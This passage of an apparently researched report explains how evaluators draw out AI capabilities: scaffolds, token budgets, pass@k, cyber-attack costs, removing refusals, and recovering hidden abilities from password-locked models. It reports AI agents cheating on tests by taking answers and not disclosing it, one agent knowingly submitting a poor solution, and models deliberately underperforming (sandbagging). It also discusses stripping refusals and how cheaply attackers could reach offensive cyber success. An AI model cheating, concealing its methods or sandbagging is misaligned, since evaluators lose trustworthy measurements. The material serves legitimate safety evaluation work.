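Petrov and Volkov had reason to expect that outsiders would find more. Project Naptime had also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a second type of software flaw from 24% to 76%. An earlier study had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, another set of hacking puzzles, and a Palisade team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks. The lower scores came from benchmark studies, where researchers may not have tried as hard as a company would when assessing a dangerous model before release. The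 gaps are therefore good evidence that published scores can be far too low, but weaker evidence that scores from companies' own safety tests are.

All these models are now old. The results are a useful record of how quickly motivated people improved on someone else's setup, but we can't infer from them how much the same effort would add today.

### How much the techniques still add

Elicitation might matter less each year now that reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested this on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GAIA is a set of assistant-style tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 of them, at two levels of difficulty, and planned three attempts at each task with every combination of model and scaffold.

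One scaffold was plain ReAct. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that carried out the steps, and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, and a fresh copy of the model then carried it out.

On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, while GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 percentage points across scaffolds. Gemini got its best result, 86%, with the scaffold that had the model plan first. With that same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 23% on the easier tasks, about 23 points below its best. An evaluator who used one scaffold for all five models would have badly underestimated some of them.

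Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier tasks, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest, but not on the harder ones, where the largest model had the largest gap. On the harder tasks, ReAct used the most tool calls and produced the most output on average, so extra text doesn't explain the gains. ReAct recovered from tool errors in 38% of the attempts that had them, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater.

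Part of the 28-point gap may come from the tools, since ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor. The figure also excludes attempts affected by a technical fault, and falls to 14 points if those count as failures. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, but anyone trying to get the best from these models would turn it on. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, which makes comparing them cleaner, and Gemini's scores on the harder tasks still differed by 11 points between them.

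Commercial coding agents now include many of these techniques. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with long built-in prompts, to-do lists for larger jobs and tools for working with files. Claude Code can also start extra instances to search code or plan. A programmer who installs either one gets a scaffold that evaluators once had to write themselves. If these products were much better than the evaluators' own software, published scores would understate the capabilities available to paying customers.

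In February, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5, and found no clear advantage for either product. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. The way the products behaved sometimes interfered with the task. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, noted at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

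*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, still lists a failure to test Claude Code and Codex among the problems with METR's work, although METR had already published this comparison.

Other comparisons do show large differences. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that one model's score can change by more than 20 points depending on the agent software used to run it. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks, 89 in the version he discusses. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026), an unsigned web page and so a weaker source, reports that Claude Code beat another developer's agent by 18 to 36 points on a test of reproducing scientific results from code. Claude Code's advantage held across three generations of Claude.

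These findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes from replacing an inadequate scaffold. METR's default scaffolds already suited its tasks, so a commercial product had little to improve. Palisade's version of Claude Code failed in the second contest because it lacked something most of the challenges required. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini's 11-point difference arose between two reasonable designs with the same tools. But it suggests that evaluators should check whether a scaffold lacks a necessary ability before they try a more elaborate structure.

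None of these experiments changed only the wording of a prompt, so they don't show how much clever phrasing adds for a 2026 model. In METR's comparison, models did no better with Claude Code and Codex than with METR's scaffolds, although the two products had much longer and more detailed prompts. This suggests that further polishing may add little once the prompt describes the task, the tools and the budget.

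Comparisons between models seem more robust than the scores themselves. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left model rankings stable. A claim that one model is better than another may therefore hold under a different scaffold even if a claim that a model scores below a danger threshold does not.

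### Errors that make a score too high

If a model saw the answers during training, the test measures its memory. METR tells evaluators to conclude that this happened only if they have specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution or a correct answer after nonsensical reasoning. A surprisingly good score is not enough. If memory has raised the score significantly, evaluators drop the task and reweight the others.

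Unpublished tasks reduce the risk. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that the company Pattern Labs had kept private. The GAIA answers that Starace used are public, but he argues that memory can't entirely explain his results, because scores would then depend on the amount of training and not on the scaffold. His argument is persuasive for Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, but less so for GPT-5.5 on the easier ones. There, the scaffold changed the score by only 4 points, which is consistent with the model remembering many of the answers.

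Overfitting to the development tasks can inflate a score even without a leak. Each time evaluators adjust the scaffold to fix a failure, they may be fitting it to quirks of those tasks. If the development score rises from 50% to 80% while the test score rises from 50% to 55%, most of the improvement won't carry over to new work, and reporting the development score as the result would hide this. METR suggests also testing a version with less tuning, since the extra adjustments may have lowered the test score.

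A developer could overfit on a larger scale by training its model for a well-known test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public and that some of the longer ones are hacking puzzles. Even if the exact test tasks were kept private, a company could train its model on similar puzzles and raise its score without a matching improvement in other work.

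Agents can also cheat, which means getting a result by a route that the rules exclude, such as finding the file that contains the expected answer. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, and every model it checked attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. A program that only checks whether the agent found the hidden string can't detect cheating. The models didn't reliably disclose it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so evaluators have to examine what the agent did.

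How evaluators count cheating can change a result more than any prompt. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts an hour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks then had no data.

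Each of these choices rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting a run with a stolen answer as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

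METR notes that prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators can't treat elicitation and cheating separately. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) describes a scaffold in which a supervisor instance had worker instances write a design document before any code. This helped on several tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed in ordinary Codex, and his system eventually reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. He then discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. Anyone who finds a large gain from a new scaffold should read the successful runs as carefully as METR reads the failed ones.

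### Errors that make a score too low

Bugs can hide ability that a model has already shown. In METR's comparison of coding agents, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this by reading runs in which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the older scaffolds, and it rescored them. Starace's technical fault was in the connection to Anthropic's models, and with one scaffold, 18% of Opus 4.7's attempts at the harder tasks never finished. Since the fault mainly affected the two structured scaffolds, counting unfinished attempts as failures made the best setups look worse and halved the apparent effect of the scaffold.

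Refusals lower scores too, and some evaluators can remove them. For example, companies let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour in public versions of their models. Weak tools also lower scores, as Palisade's second contest showed. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out now that models more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

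Gemini 2.0 Flash's test score may have been too low for more ordinary reasons. The model solved 11 of the 50 private challenges, including only 1 of the 12 hardest, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They tried two scaffolds, their own and one supplied by Pattern Labs, with default settings and a limit of 30 commands per challenge. Common failures included small syntax errors, invented command options, and repeated attempts at minor variations of the same idea.

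Under METR's guidelines, some of these failures would count as spurious, particularly the loops and any invention that recurred in the same form. An evaluator following the guidelines would have tried to fix them on development tasks, then repaired and rerun the affected challenges. The model also fell back on generic strategies when a challenge required creativity, which looks more like a real limit. The score of 11 reflects both kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many more challenges the model could have solved with better software.

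## Setting the compute budget and the number of attempts

Gemini 2.0 Flash also had to stop after 30 commands per challenge, so it may have been partway to a solution in some of the runs that Rodriguez and colleagues counted as failures. Every evaluator has to limit the length of each run and the number of runs. Raising either limit takes little skill, and on some tasks it changes the score a great deal.

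### Long runs and fresh starts

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial from parallel compute. Serial compute goes into one long run, in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes, while parallel compute is divided among several separate runs that each start from scratch. With 10 million tokens, an evaluator could allow one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million.

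A long run suits work in which each step depends on the one before, such as tracing a bug through a large program. When the model tends to commit early to one idea, starting a new run is more useful because it may begin with a better idea.

Token budgets look enormous partly because they count what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent usually rereads the record of its work before each step. If that record averages 100,000 tokens, 500 steps use 50 million tokens.

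A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute evaluators allowed. To draw theirs, McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a large budget and recorded the number of tokens, κ, at which the model first submitted a correct answer. The score at budget t is the share of runs in which κ ≤ t. If 30 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens and 45 within 10 million, the curve passes through 30% and 45% at those budgets. This costs less than repeating the test at every budget, but a model planning for only 1 million tokens might have worked differently and done slightly better.

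The slope at the right-hand end of the curve shows whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the maximum, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain in score per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 43% with 5 million tokens and 46% with 10 million is gaining about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat any gain below 1 point as a plateau.

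If a model's score is still rising with more tokens when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on its capability. A plateau doesn't prove that the model has reached its maximum, because a limit on commands or a poor scaffold can also prevent it from using its remaining tokens.

### What extra attempts add

Evaluators call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. The calculation is the same as for many people independently looking for a method that works, with attempts in place of people. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

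pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so its pass@20 is about 64%.

Making more attempts helps only someone who can recognise the correct answer. If a model is right 5% of the time, twenty attempts produce one correct answer on average, but a user who can't tell which it is and picks at random has a 5% chance of being right, however many answers the model generates.

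Most people are somewhere between those extremes. Suppose a user reads the answers in order and accepts the first that looks right. The user accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. In the table, p is still 5%.

| How well the user checks | Right after up to 20 attempts | Right with unlimited attempts |
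|---|---|---|
| Can't tell right from wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | 31% | 32% |
| Accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones | 56% | 83% |
| Never makes a mistake | 64% | 100% |

Even if a checker wrongly accepts only one in ten bad answers, two thirds of the answers they accept will be wrong, because wrong answers are so common here. Real users may do worse, since a model can repeat the same convincing mistake in many attempts.

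A benchmark's average score on a single attempt isn't enough to calculate its pass@20, because the pass@k formula applies to each task separately. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task, 20 attempts per task raise its score from 5% to 64%. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 5%.

Evaluators therefore estimate pass@k separately for each task, usually from n runs of which c succeeded. They work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains no success, and subtract it from 1:

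pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78%.

### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of longer runs, repeated answers and separate attempts within one setup. Their main experiment tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which were released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models ran at high reasoning settings in the same ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks. The team added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and one with five, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

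In the main experiment, each model had five runs at every task under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the software replied to each submission only that it had saved the answer. With oracle feedback, it told the model whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, which gives partial credit, how many points the answer had earned. In both conditions, the software then invited the model to refine its answer or try something different. A run ended when the tokens ran out or when the model kept submitting the same answer in different words. With oracle feedback, it also ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity tests used oracle feedback only.

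| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget in published tests | Budget here | Average gain from the top of the typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
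| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs (hacking puzzles) | 71 | Not compared | 50 million | Not calculated |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | Not compared | 100 million | Not calculated |

The two gains of about 12 points are averages over very different results, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. These problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

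On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have already used all the medical knowledge they had, although McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that the scaffold or the grading contributed to the plateau. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving slowly at 10 million tokens. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

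Newer models generally did more with a large budget. They solved harder tasks, and in more of their runs, but they didn't consistently need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early as the budget grew, while the later models mostly kept improving. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget every year to make scores comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

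Published scores often can't be adjusted for differences in token budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked up how 61 sources had tested models on these seven benchmarks, and 42 of them didn't report the budget.

### When somebody has the answer key

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised the score on every benchmark in the main experiment. The multipliers in the table below compare the final score with the score on the first submission. The last two columns compare one long run with ten separate runs that share the same total budget. The ten runs count as a success if any one succeeds.

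| Benchmark | Repeated submission, no feedback | Repeated submission, oracle feedback | One long run | Ten runs sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | ×1.39 | ×2.03 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | ×1.35 | ×1.45 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | ×1.24 | ×1.30 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | ×1.15 | ×1.23 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | ×1.10 | ×1.13 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

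On Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on the first submission. Repeated submissions raised this to about a third without feedback and to half with feedback. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. When told that an answer was wrong, the models continued searching, and the score kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, many of them short.

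Part of that search may have been guessing, since a model can hit on a small whole number by luck even without multiple-choice questions. Grading errors could also accumulate, since another language model graded the answers and each submission was another chance for it to pass a wrong one. When the team checked the grading, 1 of 2,186 wrong answers had passed. At that rate, by the pass@k formula, ten wrong submissions would have at most about a 0.5% chance of earning undeserved credit. The runs in the check averaged about ten submissions each, so grading errors explain very little of the gain.

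Oracle feedback is realistic when users can check answers themselves. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can use a proof checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, the feedback comes from an answer key, which someone who needs to ask the question wouldn't have. The doubled score is useful evidence that the models could find many more of the answers, but a person who asks one of them about an unsolved problem won't get that level of accuracy.

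Even 1.39 is too high for that person, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any submission was correct, even if it wasn't the model's last. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept their correct answers and the score didn't change.

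The same difficulty affects the ten separate runs. They helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and no automatic way to check an answer. A patient who receives ten different replies about a symptom is more likely to get a good one, but may not be able to tell which one it is.

On the three benchmarks with tools, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was 5 million tokens or more, near the top of the tested range. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before it could make much progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

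### Two baselines for software tasks

AISI's blog post on the same research reports that larger budgets raised performance on software engineering tasks from TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The paper gives gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on those benchmarks, but over a different range of budgets.

The blog post starts at 1 million tokens and ends at 10 million. The paper starts from the most generous budget in common use, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement comes below those budgets. The increase from 7.3 to 10 million is also only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If 25 points were spread evenly over the tenfold increase, that last part would contribute 3.4 points. The team measured 1.3, so the curve was also flattening.

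Both baselines are valid. TerminalBench sets a different time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and 7.3 million tokens is roughly what the models used in 3.3 hours. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so for most tasks the usual budget is much closer to the blog's starting point. The paper's figure is useful to an evaluator who already uses the longest limits and is deciding whether to go further. The blog's figure is more relevant to a developer whose coding agent stops after a million tokens.

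### Cybersecurity tasks

The strongest evidence for large budgets comes from cybersecurity, where an agent can see at once whether an attempt worked. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from the private hacking tasks of AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models had usually stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Models from November 2025 onwards made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

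The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On the same trend, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

The token budget also changes AISI's estimates of time horizons, which it measures at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models it tested, AISI estimates that this horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend in time horizons across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

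The direction is convincing, but the 14 hours is a loose estimate. It is longer than any task in the test, so it depends heavily on the statistical model used to calculate it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and most of the completion times are experts' estimates. AISI uses the 2.5-million limit partly because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

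A small token budget affects long tasks first. Across its own hacking puzzles and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, with a lot of variation. A limit that allows a full attempt at every ten-minute task may therefore cut off every day-long one. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and no model in its tests finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

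AISI calls such a simulated network a cyber range. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this range and on a seven-step simulation of an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and they observed no plateau. They stress that the operator needs no particular technical sophistication to do this and only has to let the model continue.

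The 59% appears to be a relative increase in the number of steps completed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 steps for the same model with up to 100 million tokens. With the larger budget, Opus 4.6 got about six steps further, but still only halfway through the attack.

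At that time, spending more on compute could not get models through the other half. Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens. These networks were also easy targets, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What a long run costs

A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on average for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 per run for The Last Ones, a figure taken from the study by Folkerts and colleagues. They list it as a cost cap, but it may be the highest cost of any run rather than a limit, because the same column gives $60 for the hacking puzzles, which AISI describes as the most that any run cost.

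Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking puzzles would cost $3,550 per model at $10 a run, or $21,300 at $60 a run. A government institute can afford this, but a university group comparing a dozen models may not be able to.

An attacker needs only one success, so the cost of a success is more informative than the cost of a run. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes an average of 1/p runs and costs an average of c/p. On one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

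These are averages, and an unlucky attacker would pay more. An attacker who ran the cheaper challenge 59 times, for about $225, would still have a 36% chance of no success. A 95% chance of at least one success would take 175 runs and about $667. Both sums are small for a criminal group, and they would fall as prices do. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved.

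That conclusion depends on being able to fail repeatedly without consequences. It applies to a criminal who tries many poorly defended systems and doesn't care which one he breaks into, but not to a state attacking one important network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route for good. Irregular accepts this limit and also notes that an unskilled attacker who can't reproduce the test software would pay more, while an attacker who invests in better tools might pay less. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, also favour counting costs, since security tests commonly measure peak ability under generous budgets.

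An evaluator can use cost per success to decide when to stop a run. If the limit is very low, runs end just short of a solution and successes are rare and expensive, while a very high limit means the evaluator pays for runs that went wrong long ago. On their difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that cost per success was lowest at a limit between these extremes, and they suggest looking for that point when setting a budget. It's a good guide to what a thrifty attacker would do, but it may be too low for a safety test because it may exclude tasks that a model solves only after tens of millions of tokens.

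A test with no successes is the hardest to interpret. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely limit of the model's ability and asks evaluators to state how much they spent, since failure after spending $2 is much weaker evidence than failure after spending $10,000. The number of runs also matters, because ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

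A group with $50,000 could make 5,000 attempts at $10 each, which would give it an even chance of succeeding at a task that the model solves once in 7,200 tries. An evaluator who makes ten runs would almost certainly miss such a rare success, and few evaluators could pay for thousands of runs on every task. Partial progress is more informative. A model that reaches step 30 of 32 before failing warrants a wider safety margin than one that stops at step 2, even though both score zero.

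### What an ordinary user can buy

When a user can easily check the result, closing this part of the elicitation gap takes mostly money and patience. Someone who wants a program that passes a set of tests can leave a coding agent running overnight, start again in the morning if it fails, and keep the version that passes. The tests provide the oracle feedback, so the user doesn't need to understand the code.

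Even in hacking, this takes far less skill than it used to. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that people with no cybersecurity expertise can solve all of its test challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. It adds that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting. The free version of a chat app doesn't offer runs of this length, so the user also has to know that such tools exist and pay for one.

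Compute can be the cheapest part of the work. In an AISI project, a model found a five-step route that an ordinary user of a computer system could have used to reach other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Someone without such colleagues might not have been able to tell whether the model's report was correct.

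When nobody can check the answers, users can't get most of the gain from extra attempts, however much they spend. Someone with a medical question can ask ten times, but the HealthBench result of 78% required a grader with a list of criteria written by doctors. Longer runs wouldn't help much either, since the models gained almost nothing from extra tokens on HealthBench. A lawyer or a doctor could pick out a good reply in their own field, so the gap between what testing reveals and what a user can reach depends on the person as well as the task.

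Users can recover some of the loss by having software choose an answer. If the wrong answers differ from one another and the correct one recurs, the most common answer is probably right, although this method fails when the model is right only one time in twenty. Users can also ask a model to compare the answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among several submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

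The newest models need less time and fewer attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that a typical solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many private individuals could afford either sum, but they couldn't simply have bought the same result, because AISI ran both models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

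## Testing fine-tuned, unrestricted and unreleased models

Many of the strongest elicitation techniques depend on special access, such as AISI's permission to switch off the Astra models' safeguards. Evaluators may test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, train the model further on the task, or examine it before release.

### Removing refusals

OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it further to remove its refusals and improve its use of a web browser. It then scored higher than the roughly 20% they estimated for human experts.

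Helpful-only models let evaluators test abilities that a fully trained model refuses to use. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. That didn't show what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, so Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version. This version fell well short of being able to run a campaign on its own, so refusals were not the only thing limiting the risk.

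A result from a helpful-only model also stays useful for longer. A company can loosen a filter or change its access rules without altering the model, and a score measured with the old filter would then be out of date.

Removing refusals doesn't help if the model answers every question, but badly. It may lack the ability, or it may have learned during training not to show it. Evaluators can train the model on the task itself to find out which.

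### What training can show that prompting can't

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit it. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the ability.

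Evaluators can't try every reasonable prompt. With fine-tuning, they don't have to find the right one, because the training makes good answers more likely whatever the wording. But a large amount of training can also teach the model something new, so the number of examples matters. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so if a model's score on new programming problems jumps after training on a single example, it almost certainly had the ability already.

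Evaluators can train a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model correct answers and train it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Evaluators can therefore use reinforcement learning when they can recognise correct answers but have none to show the model.

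### How researchers hide an ability and try to recover it

To compare these methods, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues made such password-locked models in five steps:

1. They trained a capable model to do a task as well as it could.
2. They trained a much weaker model to attempt the same task, which it did badly.
3. They trained a copy of the capable model on a mixture of answers. Problems with a password in the prompt came with the capable model's answers, and problems without it came with the weak model's answers.
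4. They tested the locked model with and without the password to measure how much ability they had hidden.
5. They tried to recover that ability without using the password, and scored the result on new problems.

The share of the hidden ability that elicitation recovers is (E − L) / (U − L), where L is the model's score when locked, U is its score with the password and E is its score after elicitation. If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 74% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

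The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions. For code, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

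The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a mediocre model produced the examples, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own real ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model can do something that no available expert can demonstrate.

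Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on code and bug explanations. It did worse on mathematics because the imitated model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. Suppose the training software compares eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, about 34% of these groups contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the model learns almost nothing from groups without one.

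A lock added at the end of training may be unusually easy to remove. In a small artificial task, models trained from the beginning with the lock needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Real models could also hide abilities in more complicated ways, or have weaker hidden abilities that are harder to bring out.

### Stronger locks and a blind test

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, added a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts could recover the ability from both kinds of locked model, but steering, which nudges the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and suggest that combining techniques improves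 the result.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, have since made steering work on password-locked models by setting one measure of a model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven such models, as much as fine-tuning did, but it failed against circuit-breaking. In one model, the measure was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked, and the ability returned at roughly +31, about 61% of the way between them. Setting the measure to zero therefore left the model mostly locked, which helps explain why simpler steering had failed.

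It also requires access to the model's internal workings and a few examples of the model answering honestly. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with such access can already use supervised fine-tuning. A November paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

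Unlike real evaluators, the researchers in all these experiments knew which models had a lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of them designed to underperform, and asked a second team to identify the underperforming ones. The first team gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second. The second team spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without training them, but classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

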